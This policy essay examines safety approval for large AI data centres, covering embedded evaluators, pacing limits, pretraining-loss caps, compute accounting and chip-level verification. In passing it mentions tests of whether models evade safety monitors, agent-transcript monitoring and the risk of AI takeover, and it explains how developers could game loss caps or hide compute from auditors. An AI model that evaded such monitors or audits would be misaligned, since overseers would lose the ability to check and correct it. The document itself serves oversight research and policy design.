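- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators would verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once, and the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much, though. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, for example.

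In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and control how fast the frontier as a whole advances. He still opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

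The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finishes a new model every 91 days and its researchers go back to the previous one during each wait, they have the newest model's help 85% of the time with a 14-day wait, 34% with a 60-day wait and 1% with a 90-day wait.

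Critics doubt that the companies should design their own restraints. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Most of the restraint so far is voluntary. In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

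Supporters of safety approval could argue that it would provide the missing enforcement. A regulator could make admitting evaluators a condition of building a large site, and a developer that refused would have fewer places to train. But the company that builds the site often isn't the one that develops the model. Oracle can let inspectors into a data centre but can't give them access to OpenAI's code, internal messages or research plans. The duty to admit evaluators would have to bind the developer directly, as in Amodei's plan, or through the terms of its lease.

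### Limits on pretraining loss

To limit the pace of progress, companies need a number that somebody can check. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested comparing models by pretraining loss, the average error when a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use loss and other measurements to agree on common limits, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has endorsed the idea of common limits.

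Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a way to pretrain a better model with the same compute. Tenobrus, a METR commentator whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers loss to compute alone for this reason. An official who approved a site on the basis of its chips would miss that improvement.

Kaplan welcomes the sharing of loss data but thinks that loss makes a poor limit on its own. His strongest evidence is that OpenAI's o3 was considerably more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, so a limit between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A cap could also encourage companies to train smaller models and rely on heavier reinforcement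 learning, which might make the models less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another objection, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Different companies' figures aren't comparable either, but three researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset to solve this (Larsen, Lifland and Westover 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

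They worry more about cheating. A model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on text that contains a Z, because the loss is −ln p and p is zero, yet the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a milder one could be hard to spot. Suppose a developer makes a model give one token in a hundred a tenth of the probability it should. Each of those tokens adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the loss, so the average loss rises by 0.023. That is about as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a year before 2026. An auditor could look for hidden ability by training the model a little further, and would also need to read the developer's code and inspect its data.

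The other problem is that companies could store up progress during a cap. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, OpenAI could accumulate improvements worth 0.078 during a six-month cap that left its research untouched. That equals about three and a half years of progress at its earlier pace, and the company could use it all when the cap ended. Larsen and colleagues want to limit research on pretraining methods as well. They also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and companies could improve the standard later.

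Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Embedded auditors would verify the results. These measurements capture what people fear better than loss or compute does, but they all require access to the company's models. Supporters of safety approval can fairly point out that outsiders can find a gigawatt site without the developer's help but can't measure the loss of a model they don't know exists.

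### The American case for building faster

People who want faster construction usually think falling behind is the greater danger. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, for AI data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand and other large projects. It directs federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land for construction. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published the same month, says American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid.

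China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States added about 50, according to the Energy Information Administration. Much of the Chinese total was solar and wind power, which produces less electricity per gigawatt than a gas or nuclear plant. If power becomes the main limit on AI, a country that builds power stations quickly will have a considerable advantage.

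Amodei describes the stakes vividly, though he draws a different conclusion about regulation. He writes that a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anyone who believes this has good reason to worry about a safety review that delays American sites for a year while Chinese builders continue.

Trump backed more data centres when he announced the September accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

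Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), but Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents.

In mid-September, the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from the costs of data centres, but no vote on AI regulation was expected soon (St. George 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). House leaders control the schedule, so this suggests that they saw residents' costs as more urgent than AI regulation, or at least easier to legislate on.

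### Fast-track zones in Britain and Europe

Britain regulates AI more willingly than the Trump administration does, but it also wants to build data centres. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 created AI Growth Zones, where they get help with planning permission and better access to power. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first zone.

In its *AI Continent Action Plan*, published in April 2025, the European Commission aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It promises simpler permits for sites that use energy and water efficiently. It also wants to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. France has gone further towards a fast track by offering investors a list of 35 sites it had already judged suitable.

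The European Union regulates large models under the AI Act while trying to speed up construction of the data centres used to train them. This combination makes sense if the danger lies in how developers behave. Someone who thinks compute itself is the best point of control could object that the EU is expanding the capacity to train models before it knows whether its rules on them work.

### The economic case

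The British government's case rests largely on an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. The government calculated that this could be worth an average of £47 billion a year to Britain over a decade. That gain would come from using AI throughout the economy, and building data centres at home would account for only part of it, because British companies can use models that run in other countries.

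Data centre investment in the United States is large enough to affect national growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of that year. This figure overstates the contribution of data centres because it includes ordinary office computers and software, and doesn't subtract imported chips and servers, which add to investment but not to GDP.

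Local gains are easier to see. A gigawatt site costs $44 billion, of which about $14 billion goes on things other than computing hardware. Much of that $14 billion pays for local construction work and brings in tax revenue. Most of the remaining money is spent on chips from outside the area.

Supporters of safety approval can reasonably answer the complaint about delay by pointing out that a faster permit helps only if the permit is what the builder is waiting for. The average wait for power is about four years in many American markets, so a six-month safety review could run alongside it and add no delay. Chips are scarce too, so if an official refused one site, the manufacturer would probably sell the chips to another, and the world would lose little computing power. A review would cause much more delay if the builder generated power on the site, or if officials took so long that approval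 became the main bottleneck. Environmental reviews, for example, have taken longer than intended.

A government could also combine speed with safety by offering land, power and quick permits to builders who accept conditions. President Biden's order of January 2025 did something similar, tying leases of federal land to security standards and to evaluations of the national-security risks of models developed there. Trump revoked it in his July order. Such a bargain is probably the most practical form of safety approval, because builders would have a reason to apply. But it wouldn't cover companies willing to build slowly on private land.

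### Halts, approval and the companies that already own capacity

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, respond to the spread of local and national moratoriums. They want governments to hold the companies accountable. It is hard to dispute that a simple halt on building is no substitute for oversight, because OpenAI would keep all the chips it uses now and the halt would not regulate how it used them. The objection applies less to safety approval, which would be a form of oversight, but if it covered only new sites it would also leave existing data centres without oversight.

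Exempting existing data centres could favour incumbents. Their facilities would become more valuable, because newcomers would have to pass a review that the established companies never faced. If approval also slowed construction, the price of renting chips would rise and the owners would earn more. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google would benefit most. OpenAI and Anthropic, as tenants, would also pay the higher prices, but their long contracts would leave them better protected than a start-up looking for its first cluster.

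The expense of applying would matter less than the delay. If a safety application cost $10 million, that would be about 0.02% of the cost of a gigawatt site and a little over 1% for a 20-megawatt one. A company that can afford a gigawatt site can afford to apply, so a high threshold would spare most newcomers. Supporters could end the exemption for existing sites by requiring the same safeguards there, perhaps with a year or two to comply. Owners would fight this hard, but without it the objection about incumbents seems to me largely correct.

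Model rules can also protect incumbents. When Amodei published his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Coordinated pacing is a more serious problem, because rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. If a regulator set the pace, competitors would not need to agree on one, which favours any public scheme, whether it applies to models or to sites.

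### Which disagreements are about values

Much of the dispute is about facts that people could in principle establish. Builders' records would show whether they wait longer for permits or for transformers. Rental prices before and after a rule took effect would give some idea of how much it protected incumbents. Evaluators with enough access could find out how much danger arises before release. The argument about China depends partly on how quickly Chinese developers would catch up if American ones slowed down. That is also a factual question, but nobody can answer it confidently in advance.

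The size of the risk is the hardest factual question, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that safety rules delayed Britain's projected gain from AI by a year, at a cost of £47 billion. British officials value the prevention of a death at roughly £2 million when they assess road schemes, so the money is equivalent to about 23,500 lives, or one in 3,000 of the population. On that valuation, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in Britain by more than one in 3,000. Somebody who expects a reduction of one in a hundred and somebody who expects one in a million can share the same values and still reach opposite conclusions. (Rules in Britain alone would probably achieve little, since most of the leading developers train their models elsewhere.)

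Parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. People differ on whether to count the future generations that such a catastrophe would prevent from existing, and on how to weigh a possible disaster against patients who are ill now. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, feels the harm of delay personally and still wants to slow down. People also disagree about who should have the power to decide. Supporters of safety approval would give more of it to the state, while the Trump administration prefers to leave most of it with the companies. Amodei worries that neither the state nor the companies can safely be trusted with AI alone.

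## What an overseer could check about a data centre's use

Officials who approve data centres will also need to find out what goes on inside them. Suppose a cloud company applies to build a one-gigawatt site, which could hold 400,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips. It expects to rent most of them to a developer of frontier models and the rest to smaller customers. Officials can learn a good deal about the site from the plans, and more by walking round it when it opens, but to learn what the chips are computing, they need records that the cloud company and its tenants keep.

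Some methods of checking would work now, while others depend on chips that nobody has made. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no prototype, and "speculative" ones are little more than ideas. The ratings are one academic's reading of the literature, so they are rough. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 mechanisms in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion paper on inference that uses the same scale. The second rater agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

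The table gives Ansari's ratings for the checks that matter most at the imagined site, along with who would hold the evidence and what it could expose:

| Check | Who holds the evidence | Readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors see for themselves | Currently deployable | Layout, suppliers, security |
| Site power readings | Site owner and utility | Currently deployable for rough estimates | How busy the site is |
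| Chip-hours from billing records | Cloud company | Currently deployable | Each customer's scale of work |
| Sorting jobs by their power and network patterns | Cloud company | Currently deployable if companies cooperate | The rhythm of a customer's research |
| Customers' identities and purposes | Cloud company | Near-term | Customer lists and plans |
| Chip registry and location checks | Chip maker or registry | Near-term | Where a company keeps its chips |
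| Operations counted by the chip | The chip itself | Requires R&D | Total computation |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Developer | Requires R&D | Little, if it works as intended |

### Before construction

Power is the easiest thing to check. The grid operator has an agreement that states the site's maximum demand, and a builder with gas turbines needs an air permit for them, so the official doesn't have to rely on the applicant's word. Many of these documents are already public. The site's power supply also limits how many chips it can run.

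The type of chip is less certain. A purchase order would be good evidence, because the official could ask NVIDIA to confirm it, but a company that plans to open in two years may not have chosen its chips. A permit could instead limit the site's total computing speed, which for 400,000 Rubins is 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a similar measure, with a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second for clusters with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The imagined site's computing speed would be 16 times that threshold. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is practical to administer, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies had a reason to mislead.

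The network plan shows how many chips could work on one job. Training a large model across the whole site requires fast links between racks, while answering customers' questions mostly requires fast links within them. An official who found a site-wide high-speed network in an application for a customer-service centre would have good reason to ask about it. The network wouldn't prove that the owner planned to train models there, since the owner might pay for it just to have that option later. Detailed network designs are trade secrets, so the official should ask only for the number of chips in each group and the speed of the links between groups.

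Company registers and signed leases identify the owner and the first tenants. These records are reliable for the parties they name, but the smaller tenants probably won't have signed anything yet. Leases also contain prices, which the official doesn't need to see.

Security plans cover guards, staff vetting and the protection of the computers. Before construction, an official can judge only the design, but an independent firm could test the actual arrangements later. The regulator would have to guard these plans closely, because they could help a burglar break in.

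The only evidence for the declared uses is the applicant's statement. The statement is still useful because inspectors can later compare it with the site's records, and the law can punish an applicant who knowingly lied.

### When the site opens

Inspectors would start by counting hardware. At 72 chips per rack, 400,000 Rubin chips fill 5,556 racks, too many to open one by one, so inspectors would check a random sample against the manufacturer's serial numbers. If 1% of the racks didn't match the approved plans, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

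Physical inspection has the strongest precedent of these methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines visits to nuclear sites with accounts of nuclear material, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. But visits take a lot of labour and can't show what happens between them. Researchers whom Ansari cites described a much more demanding audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, but judged that it wasn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

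A registry would make the count easier by giving each advanced chip an identity that it keeps from manufacture to disposal. Officials could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. One study estimated that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method can show that chips haven't gone abroad, but it isn't precise enough to show which building they are in.

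None of this can show what the chips are doing, either. A rack training a model looks the same as a rack running one to answer questions, and the inspectors whom the moratorium bill would send into data centres would also have difficulty telling them apart.

### Who the customers are

The cloud company knows its customers' names because it bills them. Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer rules for advanced AI development, modelled on the checks that banks make to prevent money laundering. These rules would also require the company to establish each large customer's identity, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. In related work that Ansari summarises, Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies could help a regulator by securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying that customers follow the rules, and enforcing them.

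An identity check adds almost nothing for the frontier developer, whose lease is worth billions of dollars. It is more useful for an unfamiliar company that suddenly wants 10,000 chips. Ansari considers the checks straightforward for each cloud company on its own. The harder part is cooperation between the companies, because a customer can rent from several and none of them sees the total.

Customer lists are commercially sensitive, and a statement of purpose can give away a research plan. Egan and Heim therefore suggested a form of monitoring that requires neither a customer's data nor its code. The cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. At 40% utilisation, a Rubin performs

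4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 5.76 × 10^18 FLOP

in an hour, so a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about 17.4 million chip-hours. A warning halfway would come at 8.7 million.

A customer using the whole site would reach that halfway point in less than 22 hours, leaving a regulator little time to act on the warning before the run ended. At sites this large, chip-hour counts work better for checking what a developer has already declared than for warning of a run in progress.

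The frontier developer may in turn have millions of customers. Identity checks on them would have to cope with a huge volume of small requests, many from automated programs, and Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. Such monitoring also seems unnecessary for overseeing a data centre, because an official who wants to know how much of the site is serving the public needs a total, not users' identities.

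### What the chips are running

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the job takes. Software can use these records to recognise AI training without reading the customer's code. In one test on a public dataset from an MIT computing cluster, classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

Even if the software classifies 95% of training jobs and 95% of other jobs correctly, half its flags can still be false alarms when training jobs are rare. At a site running 1,000 jobs, 50 of them training, it would flag about 48 training jobs and about 48 others. Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers perform when a customer is trying to mislead them. The distinction they rely on is also getting weaker as developers do more reinforcement learning.

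Power readings reveal less about both the customers and the computing work. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, or 150 kilowatts on average. The imagined site would use 24 million kilowatt-hours a day at full power, so a run of BLOOM's size would be too small to notice in the meter readings. The readings would, however, be good evidence that a supposedly idle hall was busy. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

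The regulator would depend on the developer to report a large run in advance. A useful report would state the planned number of active parameters and training tokens, the number of chips and the start date. An auditor could then check it against the billing records. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP, or about 17.4 million chip-hours on Rubins. If the records show 30 million, the developer would need to explain the difference, which may have an innocent cause such as hardware failures or a long stage of reinforcement learning.

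The EU, Britain and the United States under Biden's order all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, and Ansari found that none had an independent technical means of verifying them. Outsiders can't easily calculate training compute either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The companies treat these numbers as trade secrets, so a regulator who wanted them would have to promise to keep them confidential.

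To check whether a developer has done the required safety tests, an overseer would rely mostly on documents and people, since the developer or an outside tester has the results. An auditor would want to know that the tested model came from the declared training run, and a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the parameters) can confirm this without revealing the parameters. The hash can't confirm that the tests were any good, so someone competent has to read them and preferably repeat a few.

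### Functions built into chips

Most of these records belong to the companies under inspection, which is a weakness. Several research groups therefore want the chips to keep their own records. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and Ansari thinks they would be the least secure basis for a meter.

Engineers have proposed two stronger designs. One puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, and each block has a computing allowance that runs down with use until an authority renews it. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. The other design encloses the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a separate processor that monitors everything going in and out and keeps a running total of the computation. That processor is easier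 to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it might slow the chip down, and nobody has published an estimate of how much.

Chips might also help a developer to prove something about a job without showing the job to anyone. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a chip that can confirm to an outsider which program it ran. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had run a particular safety test, or that a training run had stayed below a threshold. Frontier training uses thousands of AI chips at once, and the versions that Ansari reviewed didn't support jobs that run on several, though NVIDIA had said that it would add this.

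In another scheme, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training. A verifier picks a few of the intervals between snapshots at random, repeats the training for each and checks that the result matches. If a run of 10^26 FLOP had 1,000 equal intervals, repeating ten of them would take 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the original compute. The verifier would need the developer's data and code, so the two sides would have to agree on a neutral cluster that both trusted. Secure and efficient protocols for this don't exist yet.

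Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions fully, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began today, that point would come between mid-2032 and late 2034. The imagined site would open long before then, so its permit couldn't depend on these functions.

Some functions would let an authority, probably in the United States, switch chips off remotely. A country that imported such chips would give that authority power over part of its economy, and better engineering can't remove this objection. Ansari therefore rates remote disablement as politically speculative, even though technically it only "requires R&D".

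*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes from the state of these tools that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it, and that better verification would allow them to restart. The writer disclaims any expertise, but the conclusion fits Ansari's ratings well. A domestic regulator has an easier job because it can demand documents, question employees and prosecute people who lie.

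### Compute accounts

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish verified accounts of how they use their compute. The method has four steps, relies on bookkeeping and needs no new chips.

The company first logs every job, with the chip type, the time and the number of chip-hours. For research jobs, the log also identifies the person responsible, the code and datasets used, and any AI agent that started the job. For inference jobs, it records the model, the account, the number of tokens and whether the output will later be used for training. It also includes the text of the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbids storing it.

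Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't. AI classifiers do some of the sorting and people do the rest. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of a random sample of the projects it counted as non-capabilities work. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

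Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with an imaginary company that shifts compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
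| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work takes the first two rows, so its share falls from 66% to 20%. If one company used the whole imagined site in these proportions, it would have 134 million chip-hours in two weeks, and its capabilities work would fall from 89 million chip-hours to 27 million. How much this would slow the company depends on how much its research relies on chips. In Tadepalli's model, the pace of progress varies with research compute to the power of 0.45, so the cut would reduce the pace to (20/66)^0.45, or 58% of what it was, if the amount of research labour stayed the same.

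The accounts would contain errors, some deliberate. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to misreport. They think additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities work might be using 26%, and the pace in Tadepalli's model would be 66% instead of 58%. That is still a large slowdown, so accounts this accurate would be good enough for a limit on research.

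They would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on large training runs. Over a year of full operation at 40% utilisation, 6% of the imagined site's compute would be 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the estimated total for training GPT-6 Astra. The regulator would need other checks to rule out an undeclared run, such as records of which chips worked together and for how long. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take over nine months on 6% of the site's chips, which gives inspectors some time to notice it.

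The 6% is a forecast for a system nobody has built, and Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. One of its more promising parts is a random sample of about 30 projects, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a company had put a tenth of its non-capabilities compute in the wrong category, the sample would include at least one miscategorised project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30), though the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

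### Which research counts

Safety research and capabilities research could be difficult to tell apart, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count all such work as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar view in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, but they would ignore activities that use very little compute. They reject the simplest rule, which is to count everything an AI company does, because they want companies to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because they think public access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what AI can do.

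Even the conversion between chips affects the result. If a company used 100,000 Rubins for research and 300,000 H100s to serve customers, research would take 57% of its compute based on 16-bit speeds and about 75% on Epoch AI's 8-bit measure. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities like these can create loopholes in laws that depend on compute. They want standards that are harder to game and work the same way across companies and countries, without discouraging safety work. A regulator could settle the conversion question quickly by choosing one measure, but the definition of capabilities research will probably need revising for years.

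### Compute outside the accounts

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) says auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that there isn't more compute they can't see. Lifland argues that almost every plan to slow AI depends on both, including plans that don't mention compute. For example, to enforce a 60-day wait before a company uses a new model in its own research, somebody has to know that none of its chips are running the model early.

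At the imagined site, the cloud company's bills would help with both jobs. If the cloud company charges the developer for 300,000 chips, the developer should be able to account for 100.8 million chip-hours every two weeks. The two companies keep their records for different reasons, so a match is more convincing than either record alone. But the bills cover only this site, and a frontier developer uses many sites.

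The public can't make the same comparison for a real company. Downing reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares describes about $800 billion of contracts for chips. But Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the filing doesn't give the company's individual payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When they wrote in early November, Anthropic hadn't filed the contracts either. They want the Securities and Exchange Commission to ask Anthropic to disclose more. They are concerned with investors, but the same documents would help anyone trying to work out how much compute Anthropic has.

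### What Anthropic disclosed in September

The nearest thing to a real compute account is a snapshot that Anthropic published in September 2026, covering the week of 13–20 July. Safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute, and research led by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Dean and Larsen's imaginary company starts with almost the same share for non-capabilities work, at 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research, or about 6%.

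Both of Anthropic's percentages are shares of research compute, so they don't show how the company divides its compute between research and serving customers. Financial figures give a partial answer. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40. Research again accounted for most of the spending in the first half of 2026. If research used two thirds of Anthropic's compute in July, safety work used about 4% of the total.

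This is a useful start, but it falls well short of what Dean and Larsen have in mind. It covers a single week, and Anthropic calculated the figures itself. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor these measurements, which would make the process more like an outside audit. It also expects the figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

Shares of compute can mislead, too. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so a low share of compute doesn't show how much effort goes into it. A regulator who demanded a higher share might get bigger safety experiments without getting better ones. According to the same report, Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August. That is more than twice AI-led research's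 share of compute, probably because the 26% counts tasks, many of which need few chips.

Anthropic published the figures partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is probably right, since computing use can be metered and research ideas can't. But there are too many jobs for people to check by hand. Anthropic's own system for reviewing what its AI agents have done flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes around 50 of them to human reviewers. An outside auditor would also have to rely on software, and would want to test its own instead of borrowing the company's.

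### Who gets to see the evidence

A full log of a company's research would be extremely valuable to its rivals because it would show which experiments the company had tried, how large they were and which ones it had followed up. It would also contain customers' conversations, some of them about illnesses or lawsuits. A regulator that collected such logs from every leading developer would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

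It makes sense to give auditors, the regulator and the public different amounts of detail. Auditors could read the logs on the company's premises and take away only totals and a list of problems. The regulator would get the totals and the list, and the public would get percentages. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* similarly suggests that some measurements may be too sensitive to share with anyone but governments or outside auditors.

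The drawback of relying on auditors is that the public has to trust them, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also share its main conclusions about risk. These terms are sensible and a government could copy them, but readers of the report couldn't judge most of the evidence that had persuaded METR. For a decision as expensive as closing part of a gigawatt site, the regulator's own staff should have access to the unredacted evidence, and so should a court if the owner appeals.

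### Why a permit needs continuing conditions

Suppose the imagined site passes every check on its opening day. The frontier developer trains one model there and then uses the chips to serve customers. Two years later the developer's lease ends, another developer moves in, and the owner replaces the Rubins with chips that are three times as fast for the same power. The building now has a speed of 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP per second, three times what the official approved, and a tenant the official has never heard of. The permit no longer describes the site, though nobody has necessarily broken a promise.

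A safety approval would therefore have to include duties that last as long as the site operates. The owner could report any new large tenant, any replacement of the chips and any change that lets more chips work together, and the regulator could review the permit each time. Between reviews, the owner would report how many chip-hours each large customer used and admit inspectors. The developer would give notice of large training runs, complete the required tests before going further, and keep records of its computing use for an auditor.

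The regulator could also limit how the chips are used. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of their proposal, estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway progress by AI that improves itself, by about a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the extra time to put stronger rules in place. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a stricter rule for a temporary pause, under which companies would have to use all their compute for inference. That would be easier to check than a 15% cap because auditors wouldn't have to decide which research counted, although they would still have to make sure the output wasn't being used for training.

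The developer may not have signed the permit, so the regulator would have to make the owner write the developer's duties into the lease. That would work for this site as long as the penalty for breaching those duties was greater than the loss of one lease. A separate law that applied directly to the developer would still have to require it to keep accounts of all its compute, including chips it rents elsewhere.

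## Which training an approval rule for large sites would reach

A rule that requires safety approval for large new data centres covers only training that needs such a site. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for a compute threshold to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and the models that developers can train below the threshold must not be dangerous. Whether a site rule meets these conditions depends on the size threshold in the law, which legislators could define by power, number of chips, computing speed or network speed.

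### Four ways to define a large site

Power is the easiest of these to check, but a limit in megawatts allows more computation with each generation of chips. A megawatt of NVIDIA's Rubin chips performs three times as much computation as a megawatt of H100s.

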